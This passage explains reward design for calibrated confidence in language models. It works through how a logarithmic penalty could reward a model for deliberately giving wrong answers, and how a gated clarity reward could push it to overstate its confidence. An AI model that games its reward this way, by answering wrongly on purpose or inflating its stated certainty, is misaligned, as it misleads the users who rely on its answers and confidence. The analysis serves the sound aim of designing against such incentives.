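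*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, another common way to score forecasts, could encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Under that penalty, a model that has a 60% chance of being right and reports it accurately would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it. Under the Brier score, the wrong answer also earns 0, but the accurately reported attempt averages 0.36.

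A developer could add a gated reward for clarity to this formula, but the two parts might interfere. Suppose readers find hedged explanations less clear, so that a model stating full confidence gets a clarity score 0.2 higher than one stating none, with the score rising evenly in between. If clarity has a weight of 1 and counts only when the answer is right, the total reward is highest when

p = a + (0.2 × a) / 2.

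A model with a 60% chance of being right would then do best by claiming 66% confidence. It would exaggerate more if clarity had a larger weight. The developer could avoid this by removing the statement of confidence before the listener scores the explanation.

A model's confidence can also be less reliable on subjects it wasn't trained on. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on general-knowledge questions with a reward based only on the Brier score. The model's average calibration error was about 16 percentage points on questions of the same kind but 33 points on school mathematics. A reader who had learned to trust its confidence on general-knowledge questions could be badly misled when it answered a mathematics question.

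A single confidence score also doesn't show where an argument might be wrong. *RL-ARC* (2026) goes a little further by having the model state its confidence in both its reasoning and its answer. For an explanation of 7^100, it would be even more useful if the model could state that it is sure of the four-digit cycle but less sure that 100 is a multiple of 4, because the reader would then know which step to check.
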